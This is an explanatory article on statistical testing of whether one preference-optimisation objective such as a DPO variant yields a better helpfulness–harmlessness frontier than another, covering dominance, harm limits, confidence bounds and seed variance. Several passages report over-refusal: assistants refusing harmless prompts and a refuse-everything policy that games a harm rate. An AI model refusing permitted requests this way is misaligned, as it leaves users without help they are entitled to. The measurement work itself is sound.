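# Statistical tests for whether one preference-optimisation objective gives a better helpfulness–harmlessness frontier than another

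## Training objectives and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better answer. Developers use it to make chat assistants helpful and to keep them from giving harmful answers. These aims often conflict. The most useful reply to a dangerous request tends to be the most harmful one, and an assistant that refuses every sensitive question fails the many people who ask for innocent reasons.

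Researchers often introduce new training objectives (loss functions, which training minimises) and often report gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models with their own objective and with several earlier methods. They generated one answer per prompt on a test set of about 3,000 entries, and only their objective improved both helpfulness and safety on both models. Such a result may not be due to the objective, because the scores depend on a finite set of prompts, an imperfect scoring model and a few training runs. Different prompts, a different scoring model or new training runs would have given somewhat different scores.

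### Preference data and the DPO loss

The conflict already appeared in the first large experiments. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two separate sets of preferences. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. The team then trained preference models, which score answers numerically, and found that a preference model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other.

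At that time the usual way to put such data to work was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers fit a reward model to the preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Take a single prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under the penalised objective then has a known form:

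$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\frac{e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to the prompt, $\pi_0(y)$ is the same for the reference model, and $Z$ is a constant, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, plus $\beta \log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and in that difference $Z$ cancels. What is left is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is shortest to write with $g_\theta(y) = \log\,[\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y)]$, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer:

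$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_i^{+}) - g_\theta(y_i^{-})\,]\big)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ preference pairs. Pair $i$ has a preferred answer $y_i^{+}$ and a rejected answer $y_i^{-}$ to the same prompt. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$, so the square bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. With the smaller $\beta$, the model therefore has to move much further from the reference before the loss becomes small.

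In the standard account, a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point and a small $\beta$ lets it move further away. But Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, pointed out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a small $\beta$ shrinks every training step. In runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with a fixed learning rate and a plain optimiser, the smallest values of $\beta$ left the model almost where it began. Drift from the reference model, measured as KL divergence per token, peaked at 0.83 for $\beta = 0.002$ and fell to 0.54 for $\beta = 0.01$. The adaptive optimisers that most engineers use hide part of this effect.

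Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, observed a pronounced decline in the likelihood of the preferred answers when they trained a Gemma-2 model with DPO, and they link it to worse writing. Researchers therefore learn little from comparing objectives at a single value of $\beta$. They need a sweep, which is the set of models that one objective produces at several settings, where a setting is one choice of the objective's adjustable values.

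DPO on its own has no separate dial for safety. Several variants add one:

- Constrained objectives maximise helpfulness subject to a ceiling on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this with reinforcement learning, and Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, carried the idea over to DPO.
- Weighted objectives add the two aims together. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, start from a weighted sum of DPO losses, one per quality, while *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses a combined reward, $(1-w)$ times harmlessness plus $w$ times helpfulness.
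- SafeDPO edits the data: it swaps the labels when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other safe, drops pairs in which both are unsafe, and adds a safety margin to the loss.

Objectives of this family need relatively little memory to try. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once and DPO only two. That probably helps explain why there are so many of these objectives to compare.

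### How researchers score the two qualities

One common approach scores answers with two trained models. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. The team used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, designed so that zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Nguyen and colleagues used public models of this type and reported the average reward and the share of answers with a cost of zero or less.

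The choice between averaging the harm scores and counting the answers that score above zero can matter a good deal, because many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones in an average but not in a count. The rest of the discussion uses the count, expressed as a harm rate, which is the share of answers to a stated set of prompts that the scorer classifies as harmful.

The scorer can also be a judge model, which is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. *AMoPO* (2025) gives GPT-4o a list of faults and asks for a verdict of Safe or Unsafe. The list includes hate speech, incitement to crime and any curse word, so a harm rate means little without the judge's instructions. For helpfulness, judges often compare two answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. With GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov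 and colleagues reported win rates against human-written summaries of about 61% for DPO and 57% for the reinforcement-learning method PPO. Judges also make mistakes, which add to the uncertainty.

A harm rate alone is easy to game, because a program that replies "I can't answer that" to everything has a harm rate of zero. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models had this problem to a lesser degree, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They reasoned that refusing is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a risky request, and that their harmlessness data did little to show what a better reply would look like. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger proportion of helpfulness prompts.

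Incoherent answers can also make a harm score uninformative. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained a Llama-3.1 model with DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, the quality of its answers collapsed, and they judged that its harm score no longer reflected safety. They therefore report three numbers together: harmful answers to malicious prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that sound risky, and a judge's rating of general quality from 1 to 5.

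Refusals of harmless prompts should be reported separately from unsafe answers, because a low rate of one does not imply a high or low rate of the other. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both rates in 21 open models and found practically no correlation between them ($r = -0.03$). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the toxic ones. The Indian model Airavata did badly on both, with 40.70% refused and 11.70% answered unsafely. The harmless requests that Llama-3-8B refused included one for help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

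### Reading a trade-off plot

With one number for helpfulness and one for harm, every model becomes a point on a plot. Put the harm rate on the horizontal axis and the win rate on the vertical, and the best place to be is the top left corner. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Win rate (helpfulness) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 62% | 9% |
| Q | 58% | 4% |
| R | 55% | 6% |
| S (refuses everything) | 3% | 0% |

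One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Q dominates R because it wins more often and does less harm, so nobody would have a reason to choose R on these numbers. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P is more helpful but less safe. The choice between them depends on how much harm a user of the model will tolerate.

S is useless, but no other model in the table dominates it because none has a harm rate as low as zero. S is therefore Pareto optimal, which Xie and colleagues define as the absence of any alternative that is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one. Because a model can be Pareto optimal without being useful, comparisons usually include a harm limit, a highest allowed harm rate that the researchers fix in advance, and then ask which model is most helpful below it. With a limit of 5%, P and R are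 excluded, and Q is much more helpful than S.

In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. With these rates, it dominates Llama-3-8B on that benchmark, but not DeepSeek-R1-7B, which refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. These comparisons are between single models. An objective produces a curve of models, called its frontier, so dominance between frontiers must be defined separately.

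### What chance can do to a comparison

The 4% and 6% in the table are estimates of how often Q and R give harmful answers. Suppose each came from 500 prompts, with 20 harmful answers from Q and 30 from R. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would have produced slightly different counts, and the standard error measures the typical size of these differences. For a share $p$ out of $n$ independent prompts, it is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 0.9 percentage points for Q.

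To test whether Q respects the 5% limit, the researchers start from the null hypothesis that its true harm rate is 5% or higher. They reject this hypothesis only if the data would be surprising if it were true. Rejecting it when it is true is a false positive, which here means that an unsafe model passes as safe. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% risk of a false positive.

A convenient way to carry out the test is a one-sided confidence bound, a ceiling calculated so that it lies above the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply one to the average cost of a newly trained model, on prompts kept apart for the purpose:

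$$U = \bar{Z} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the average score over $m$ answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a value from the standard table of the t-distribution, about 1.65 for a 5% risk and a large sample. If each harmful answer counts as 1 and each harmless one as 0, the bound for Q is 4% plus 1.65 times 0.88 percentage points, or 5.4%. This is above the limit, so the test on 500 prompts does not show that Q is safe enough, although it may well be. With 80 harmful answers out of 2,000, the observed rate would still be 4%, but the bound would fall to 4.7%, which passes.

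The formula assumes a large sample and is unreliable when harmful answers are very rare. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts has $s = 0$, so its bound is exactly zero, even though a model with a true harm rate of 3% would give no harmful answers to 100 prompts about one time in twenty. For counts near zero, statisticians use exact bounds based on the binomial distribution.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that Q dominates R. If the two models answered separate samples of 500 prompts each, the 2-point difference in harm has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.65 standard errors gives a lower bound slightly below zero, so the data do not rule out that Q is no safer than R. The evidence on helpfulness is weaker, because Q leads by 3 points with a standard error of about 3.1, if the win rates also rest on 500 prompts each. Both differences in the table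 could therefore be due to chance. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually make the comparison more precise.

Concluding that Q and R are equally good would be just as wrong, because a test that finds no difference may have had too little data. Kruzhilov compared DPO with a rescaled version of its loss over eight pairs of training runs and found no significant difference, but notes that the tests do not establish equivalence. To show that one model is "no worse" than another, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a drop in performance would still count as no worse, and then rule out anything larger.

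The bounds above describe two trained models, Q and R. Testing them on a thousand more prompts would measure their performance more precisely, but would not show whether the objective used to train Q would produce an equally good model from a different random seed or at a different $\beta$.

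## What it means for one objective to have a better frontier

Comparing two objectives requires a rule for choosing which of their models to compare. A natural rule is to fix a harm limit and compare each objective's most helpful model below that limit. Constrained objectives, such as the one Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, already have this form.

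To write the rule down, let $s$ stand for a setting of objective A. Let $h_A(s)$ and $r_A(s)$ be the win rate and the harm rate of A's models at that setting, averaged over all prompts of the kind under study and over training seeds. The highest expected helpfulness that A reaches with a harm rate of at most $c$ is then

$$H_A(c) = \max\{\,h_A(s) : r_A(s) \le c\,\}$$

and A's frontier is the curve that $H_A(c)$ follows as $c$ varies. The curve never falls as $c$ rises, because a looser limit excludes fewer models. With the same definition for objective B, the quantity of interest is the difference

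$$D(c) = H_A(c) - H_B(c)$$

If $D(4\%)$ is 3 points, A can achieve 3 points more helpfulness than B with a harm rate of at most 4%. If no setting of an objective meets the limit, $H(c)$ is undefined and the comparison needs a separate rule.

### Three readings of "better"

When researchers write that one objective has a better frontier, they sometimes mean that one model beats another. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, describe their result as a shift of the frontier upward and to the right. But the frontier in their plot runs through different methods, with plain supervised fine-tuning at the helpful end and three safety methods that give up some helpfulness. Their objective has a constant that sets the size of the safety penalty, and they found that a small value penalised unsafe answers too little and a large one reduced helpfulness. The rival methods have adjustable settings too, and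 one of them might have done better at a different setting.

Settings alone can change a model's scores a lot. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares many ways of training language models that use tools, and the models' safety and helpfulness scores lie close to one downward-sloping line ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for safety and helpfulness together only gave another point on the line. If two objectives share such a line, a model trained with one will usually differ on both scores from a model trained with the other, even though neither objective is better.

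Another way to define a better frontier is to compare the objectives at the same preference weights. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their RACO method and two earlier methods at the same five helpfulness weights, from 0.2 to 0.8.

The remaining reading compares them at equal harm, as $D(c)$ does. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with verbosity in place of harm, and reports that its DPO variant is more helpful than ordinary DPO at comparable or lower verbosity along almost the whole frontier.

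### Why equal weights can mislead

A weight goes into the training loss, and the harm rate that comes out depends on everything else in the training as well. Here are two invented objectives, each run at three weights on safety:

| Safety weight | A: win rate | A: harm rate | B: win rate | B: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 6% | 62% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 4% | 58% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 2% | 52% | 4% |

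B is more helpful than A at every weight, by 2 to 4 points, because the same weight makes it less cautious. But with a harm limit of 4%, A's best model wins 55% of the time and B's wins 52%, so $D(4\%)$ is 3 points in A's favour. With a limit of 6%, A still leads, by 60% to 58%. With a limit of 9%, B leads by 2 points, though perhaps only because nobody ran A at a weight below 0.2.

In Chen and colleagues' results, RACO's models at high weights on harmlessness were slightly less harmless than the rival methods' models but much more helpful. The result of a comparison at those weights therefore depends on how the judge combines the two qualities. They instructed their judge, GPT-5.1, to put harmlessness first. On one Gemma model, it preferred RACO's answers to those of the two rivals in 48% and 46% of cases when the weight on helpfulness was 0.2, and in 55% and 64% when that weight was 0.8.

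Part of the explanation is that the methods use the weight differently. The simpler method multiplies the gradient of each loss by its weight and adds the results. RACO starts from the same sum, then adds a correction meant to keep the model from getting worse on either aim. A weight of 0.8 therefore leads to different training steps under each method. Many pairs of objectives have no weight in common, since one may use a weighted sum and the other a safety margin. Agnihotri and colleagues also ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean to a user. A harm rate of 4% is easier for a user to understand.

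Comparing models at equal weights can show that A's frontier is nowhere worse than B's if, at every weight, A's model is at least as helpful and at least as safe as B's. For any harm limit $c$, A's model at the same weight as B's best model within the limit also meets the limit and is at least as helpful, so $D(c)$ cannot be negative. The table above does not meet this condition, because A's models are safer at each weight but less helpful.

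### Gaps in a sweep and random mixtures

A sweep gives a few isolated points. Researchers often join them with a line, but nobody has trained the models this line implies between the points, and performance doesn't always change smoothly between settings. In one of the DPO sweeps in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning*, helpfulness collapsed at some settings and results jumped at others. Drawing the frontier as a staircase is safer because it uses only trained models. In the table, A's most helpful model under a 5% limit on harm rate is still the one with a win rate of 55% and a harm rate of 4%.

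No experiment can rule out that an untried setting would do better, so for a test, researchers have to define $H_A(c)$ over a list of settings fixed beforehand. The lists for the two objectives should be similar in size, because the best of twenty settings will tend to beat the best of three even when the objectives are equally good.

There is a way to fill the gaps without more training. For each prompt, the operator picks one of two models at random, the first with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Both scores are averages over answers, so the expected scores of the mixture are

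$$r = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2, \qquad h = p\,h_1 + (1-p)\,h_2$$

An even mixture of A's 4% and 6% models has an expected harm rate of 5% and an expected win rate of 57.5%. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture passes through every point on the straight line between the two models. A mixture can also beat a third policy on both objectives. In a test problem in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), choosing between two policies with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 gave better averages on both than another policy did. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies decisions that trade performance against fairness, proves that random mixtures reach exactly the hull of the original frontier, which is the curve a string would follow if stretched over the outermost points. Mixing therefore improves on the original frontier only where that frontier curves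 inward.

Whether such a mixture is acceptable depends on what the harm limit is for. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives medical treatment as an example where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. Users of a chat assistant can resend a prompt. If the 6% model answers a dangerous request and the 4% model refuses it, a user of the even mixture has an 87.5% chance of getting the dangerous answer within three tries.

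The timing of the operator's coin flip also matters. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a mixture is a one-time choice between two policies. A company that chose its model this way would have an expected harm rate of 5%, but half the time it would run the 6% model permanently.

Mixing with a model that refuses everything is the most awkward case, because it can bring any model's harm rate under any limit above zero. Suppose the refusing model wins 3% of comparisons. If B's model, with its 9% harm rate, answers four prompts in nine and the refusing model answers the rest, the harm rate is 4% and the win rate is about 29%, but the dangerous requests that reach B's model still get the same answers.

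Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, use randomness more selectively. Their program scores several candidate replies and a refusal for each prompt, then assigns them probabilities under a cap on the added risk. The system's performance depends on this selection step as well as the trained model, so crediting it to the training objective would be misleading. The definition of $H(c)$ above excludes mixtures. Researchers who want to include them should say so in advance and allow them for both objectives.

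### What weighted sums miss

Mixtures also help explain a weakness of objectives that add helpfulness and safety together. For example, model X might have a win rate of 48% and a harm rate of 2%, Y 51% and 4%, and Z 60% and 6%. None dominates another, and Y is the best choice if the harm rate is limited to 5%. If each model's score is its win rate minus $k$ times its harm rate, in percentage points, Y beats X only if $k$ is below 1.5, and beats Z only if $k$ is above 4.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects Y.

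This happens because Y lies below the straight line from X to Z, where the frontier curves inward. Models with equal scores also lie on a straight line, and as *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains, such a line cannot be tangent to the frontier where it curves inward. If mixing is allowed, leaving out Y loses nothing, because an even mixture of X and Z has the same harm rate as Y and wins 54% of the time. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* proves more generally that when mixtures are allowed, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

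A language model samples its answers at random, so in principle a single model could learn to behave like the mixture, and a frontier over all conceivable models would not curve inward. Real training may fall short of this because networks and training time are limited and the loss differs from the final scores. Agnihotri and colleagues built a toy problem with a known frontier. Policies trained with DPO on labels from a weighted sum of two rewards missed large parts of it, while maximising one reward and keeping the other above a set minimum came close to it.

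Another remedy is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which ranks models by their worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is a win rate of 60% with a harm rate of 2%, and each point of harm counts four times, the worst shortfalls are 12 for X, 9 for Y and 16 for Z, so Y comes first. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), this method can reach every part of a frontier, but it converges slowly because taking the maximum makes the loss non-smooth. Its advantage also depends on there being a trade-off between the objectives. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), which applies the method to the software around AI agents, one candidate was best on both objectives of a benchmark.

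An objective with a weighted loss may therefore match its rival at limits of 2% and 6% but fall behind at 5%. Researchers who test only at 2% and 6% would not notice the difference.

### The claim and its null hypothesis

To turn dominance into something testable, researchers choose harm limits $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and a non-inferiority margin $\delta$, the largest loss of helpfulness that still counts as "no worse". The claim that A has the better frontier then becomes:

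$$D(c_j) > -\delta \ \text{ for every } j, \quad\text{and}\quad D(c_j) > 0 \ \text{ for at least one } j$$

The null hypothesis is that this is false:

$$D(c_j) \le -\delta \ \text{ for at least one } j, \quad\text{or}\quad D(c_j) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

In words, either A trails by more than the margin at some limit, or it isn't ahead at any limit. In the table of invented objectives, $D$ is 3, 2 and −2 points at limits of 4%, 6% and 9%. If those are the true values, the claim holds with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 1.

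Whoever claims an improvement bears the burden of proof. If the null hypothesis is dominance, a careless reader could mistake a lack of data for confirmation, so *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) uses non-dominance as the null.

Medical statisticians test claims of the same form. In *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider a new treatment that should be better than the old one on at least one outcome and not much worse on any. They cite simulations in which most existing tests were very conservative, meaning that such tests often miss real improvements. Farzaneh and Simeone's (2026) monograph on choosing settings with statistical guarantees, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, also requires every part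 of a claim to hold. Their null hypothesis is that at least one risk exceeds its threshold, and they reject it only if the weakest piece of evidence is strong enough.

If $\delta$ is zero, A must be at least as good at every limit, and a test cannot reliably confirm this when the two objectives are equal at one of them. Suppose $D(4\%)$ is exactly zero. A valid test with a 5% error rate may pass A at most 5% of the time when the true difference is negative, even if it is only −0.001 points. This holds however close to zero the negative difference is, and the data then look almost the same as data from a true difference of zero, so A also passes at most 5% of the time when the difference is zero. Neither more prompts nor a large lead at the other limits can raise that rate. With a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 0.5, A would pass at that limit about 99% of the time.

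Exact or near ties are quite likely at the ends of a frontier. When the limit on harmfulness is close to zero, the only models that meet it under either objective may be ones that refuse almost everything. At the other end, two weighted versions of DPO may both become ordinary DPO when the weight on safety is zero.

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to show that one income distribution is better than another at every level of income. *Posterior Probabilities for Lorenz and Stochastic Dominance of Australian Income Distributions* (2020) recounts Davidson and Duclos's result that, with continuous distributions, a test can never reject non-dominance over the full range. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016) state in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* that no valid test is more powerful than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random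 5% of the time. This is because tiny changes in the tails of a distribution can create or destroy dominance, and no sample is large enough to rule them out. Statisticians therefore restrict the range or relax the claim slightly. The claim about $D(c)$ does both, since it covers only a list of limits and allows a margin.

### Who should choose the limits

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call the choice of a restricted range "somewhat arbitrary", so it matters who makes it. The inventors of an objective have an interest in choosing limits at which it does well, and they know which limits those are once they have seen the results. The people who will run the model, or be accountable for it, are better placed to decide how much harm is tolerable. In an example from Farzaneh and Simeone, a wireless network operator must keep packet errors below one in 100,000, coverage above 95% and delay below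 30 milliseconds, and tries to maximise the data rate only after meeting those limits.

Chat assistants have no such agreed figures. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also note that safety requirements change with social norms, regulation and the setting where people use a model. A research team that does not know who will use its objective could measure the harm rates of well-known models on the same prompts with the same judge, choose several limits that span those rates, and publish the limits before training begins.

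Even well-chosen limits leave gaps. Because $H$ never falls as the limit loosens, results at two limits $c_1 < c_2$ do restrict what can happen at a limit $c$ between them:

$$D(c) \ge H_A(c_1) - H_B(c_2)$$

In the table, $H_A(4\%)$ is 55% and $H_B(6\%)$ is 58%, so A could trail B by up to 3 points between these limits, although it leads at both. For example, if the researchers had also run B at a weight of 0.7 and obtained a win rate of 57% with a harm rate of 4.5%, $D$ would still be 3 points at 4% and 2 points at 6%, but A would trail by 2 points at 5%. Outside the tested range, there is no such bound on how far A could trail, and a team that tested only at 4% and 6% would not learn that A is behind at 9%.

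$D(c)$ also compares averages over prompts, so A can have a higher win rate at every limit and still give worse answers to, say, most medical questions. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give a similar example, in which a new training programme raises the average performance of a group of athletes while a quarter of them do worse.

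## How prompts, judges and training runs make scores vary

The helpfulness $H_A(c)$ and the difference $D(c)$ are averages over all prompts of a kind and all training seeds, so nobody can observe them directly. A research team has only a few trained models, hundreds or thousands of prompts, usually one answer to each prompt, and a judge's verdict on each answer.

The bounds for models Q and R used only the spread of scores across prompts. An interval of that kind includes some sources of variation and leaves out others:

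| Source of variation | In an interval calculated from prompts? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes | More independent prompts |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes | More prompts, or more answers to each |
| Judge errors that fall at random | Yes | More prompts |
| Judge errors that favour one objective | No | A better judge, or human labels |
| Training seed | No | More training runs |
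| Base model | No | More base models |

Such an interval can support a claim about two trained models under a given judge. To compare the two objectives, the team also needs to know how much scores vary between training runs.

### Prompts and sampled answers

The formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ assumes $n$ independent prompts, but many large test sets consist of variations on a small set of requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 200 harmful requests into 216,486 prompts by translating them into 60 languages and swapping key phrases. A model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the others. With $k$ versions of each request and a correlation of $\rho$ between their scores, the variance of the average score is $1+(k-1)\rho$ times what the formula gives. If $\rho$ were 0.1, a set of this size would carry about as much information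 as 2,000 independent prompts. Researchers can account for this by treating each original request and its versions as a single unit.

The answers are random too, because a language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a sampling seed, which plays no part in training, fixes the draws. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers.

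At temperature 1.0, 13% to 24% of prompts got different labels when the sampling seed changed. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes these changes to rounding differences on the graphics processors and inconsistent labelling by the judge.

These numbers matter less when comparing averages, because random changes in both directions largely cancel over many prompts. One answer per prompt is often enough to estimate a harm rate, though not to decide whether a model is safe on a particular request. Changing the temperature, however, can shift the average. The four models complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of answers, perhaps because some of their answers no longer made sense. Both objectives should therefore be tested at the same temperature, preferably the one users will get.

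### Training seeds and base models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effects of different stages of training. For each of 25 data recipes, or ways of selecting pretraining text, they used three billion-parameter base models that differed only in the pretraining seed. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, both using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and changed only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 harmful prompts, worded to get past refusals, 20 times each. The score was the share of answers that were not refusals.

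The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this score between models, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%. These shares are rough. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with a second judge that share fell to 23%. On harmless prompts, the base model accounted for 72%. But the base model and the post-training seed together accounted for more than a third of the variance in every version Chang and colleagues calculated.

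The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between base models and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Random sampling of answers contributed only 0.15 points, but would have contributed about 0.7 with one answer per prompt. The choice of prompts would add about 0.6 points, judging by the spread across prompts that the team reports for one recipe. An interval calculated from prompts would therefore have left out most of the uncertainty. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons gave the opposite order to the recipes' six-model averages, falling to 14.8% for recipes at least 2 points apart.

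The experiment compared data recipes, and nobody has shown that the spread is the same for larger models or other objectives. Its judge also counted about half of all answers as non-refusals, and a rate near 50% can vary more than a harm rate of 4%.

In a small test from the same paper that is closer to the present question, Chang and colleagues ran DPO on one fine-tuned model with three seeds, which again changed only the order of the examples. The three resulting models refused 37.3%, 29.7% and 30.9% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky. Repeating the first run with the same seed gave 36.7%, so most of the spread came from the seed.

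The model that refused the most harmless prompts also refused the most on each of the harmful sets. On StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful prompts, the three models refused 91.2%, 88.3% and 89.9% of requests. The order of the training examples moved the model along the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a comparison sets a limit on harm, the seed can therefore determine whether a setting passes, and the runs that pass by luck will tend to be the less helpful ones.

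In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse political manipulation. When they replaced training answers from an outside source with the model's own checked answers, refusals of 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The standard error from the prompts is about 2.7 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the drop. But the training setup lists a single seed, 42. If seeds moved this model as much as they moved the smaller model on OR-Bench, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, the 10-point drop would be only 1.6 standard errors, counting both prompts and seeds. With the smaller spread that Chang and colleagues found on XSTest, about 1.7 points, it would be 2.8. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than the prompts alone suggest, but the effect is probably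 real, since the same replacement in another version of the training data lowered refusals from 25.2% to 4.4%.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose a team trains $m$ models with one objective at one setting, changing only the seed, and gives all of them the same $n$ prompts. The variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{mn}$$

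Here $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between training runs, $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between prompts (some are harder for every model), and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance specific to one model's answer to one prompt, including random sampling and random judge errors. Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not $\sigma_R^2/m$.

For an invented example, take a win rate near 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, close to the 2.1 above. A single win or loss then has a variance of 2,500 squared points, of which 1,000 might come from the prompt and 1,500 from the rest. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

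| Training runs | Prompts | Answers judged | Standard error, prompts only | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With a single run, the full standard error never falls below 2 points, regardless of the number of prompts. Five runs on 500 prompts each give a more precise estimate than one run on 10,000 prompts, and require judging a quarter as many answers.

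Adding prompts can make false positives more likely if the team ignores the variation between training runs. Suppose two objectives are equally good, and the team trains one model with each and tests them on separate prompts. A one-sided test that uses only the spread across prompts should give a false positive 5% of the time, but in this example it does so 11% of the time with 500 prompts per model, 21% with 2,000 and 34% with 10,000. The two models differ slightly by chance, and a larger test set makes that difference easier to detect. The test is valid for comparing the two models, and the error comes from treating its result as a comparison of the objectives.

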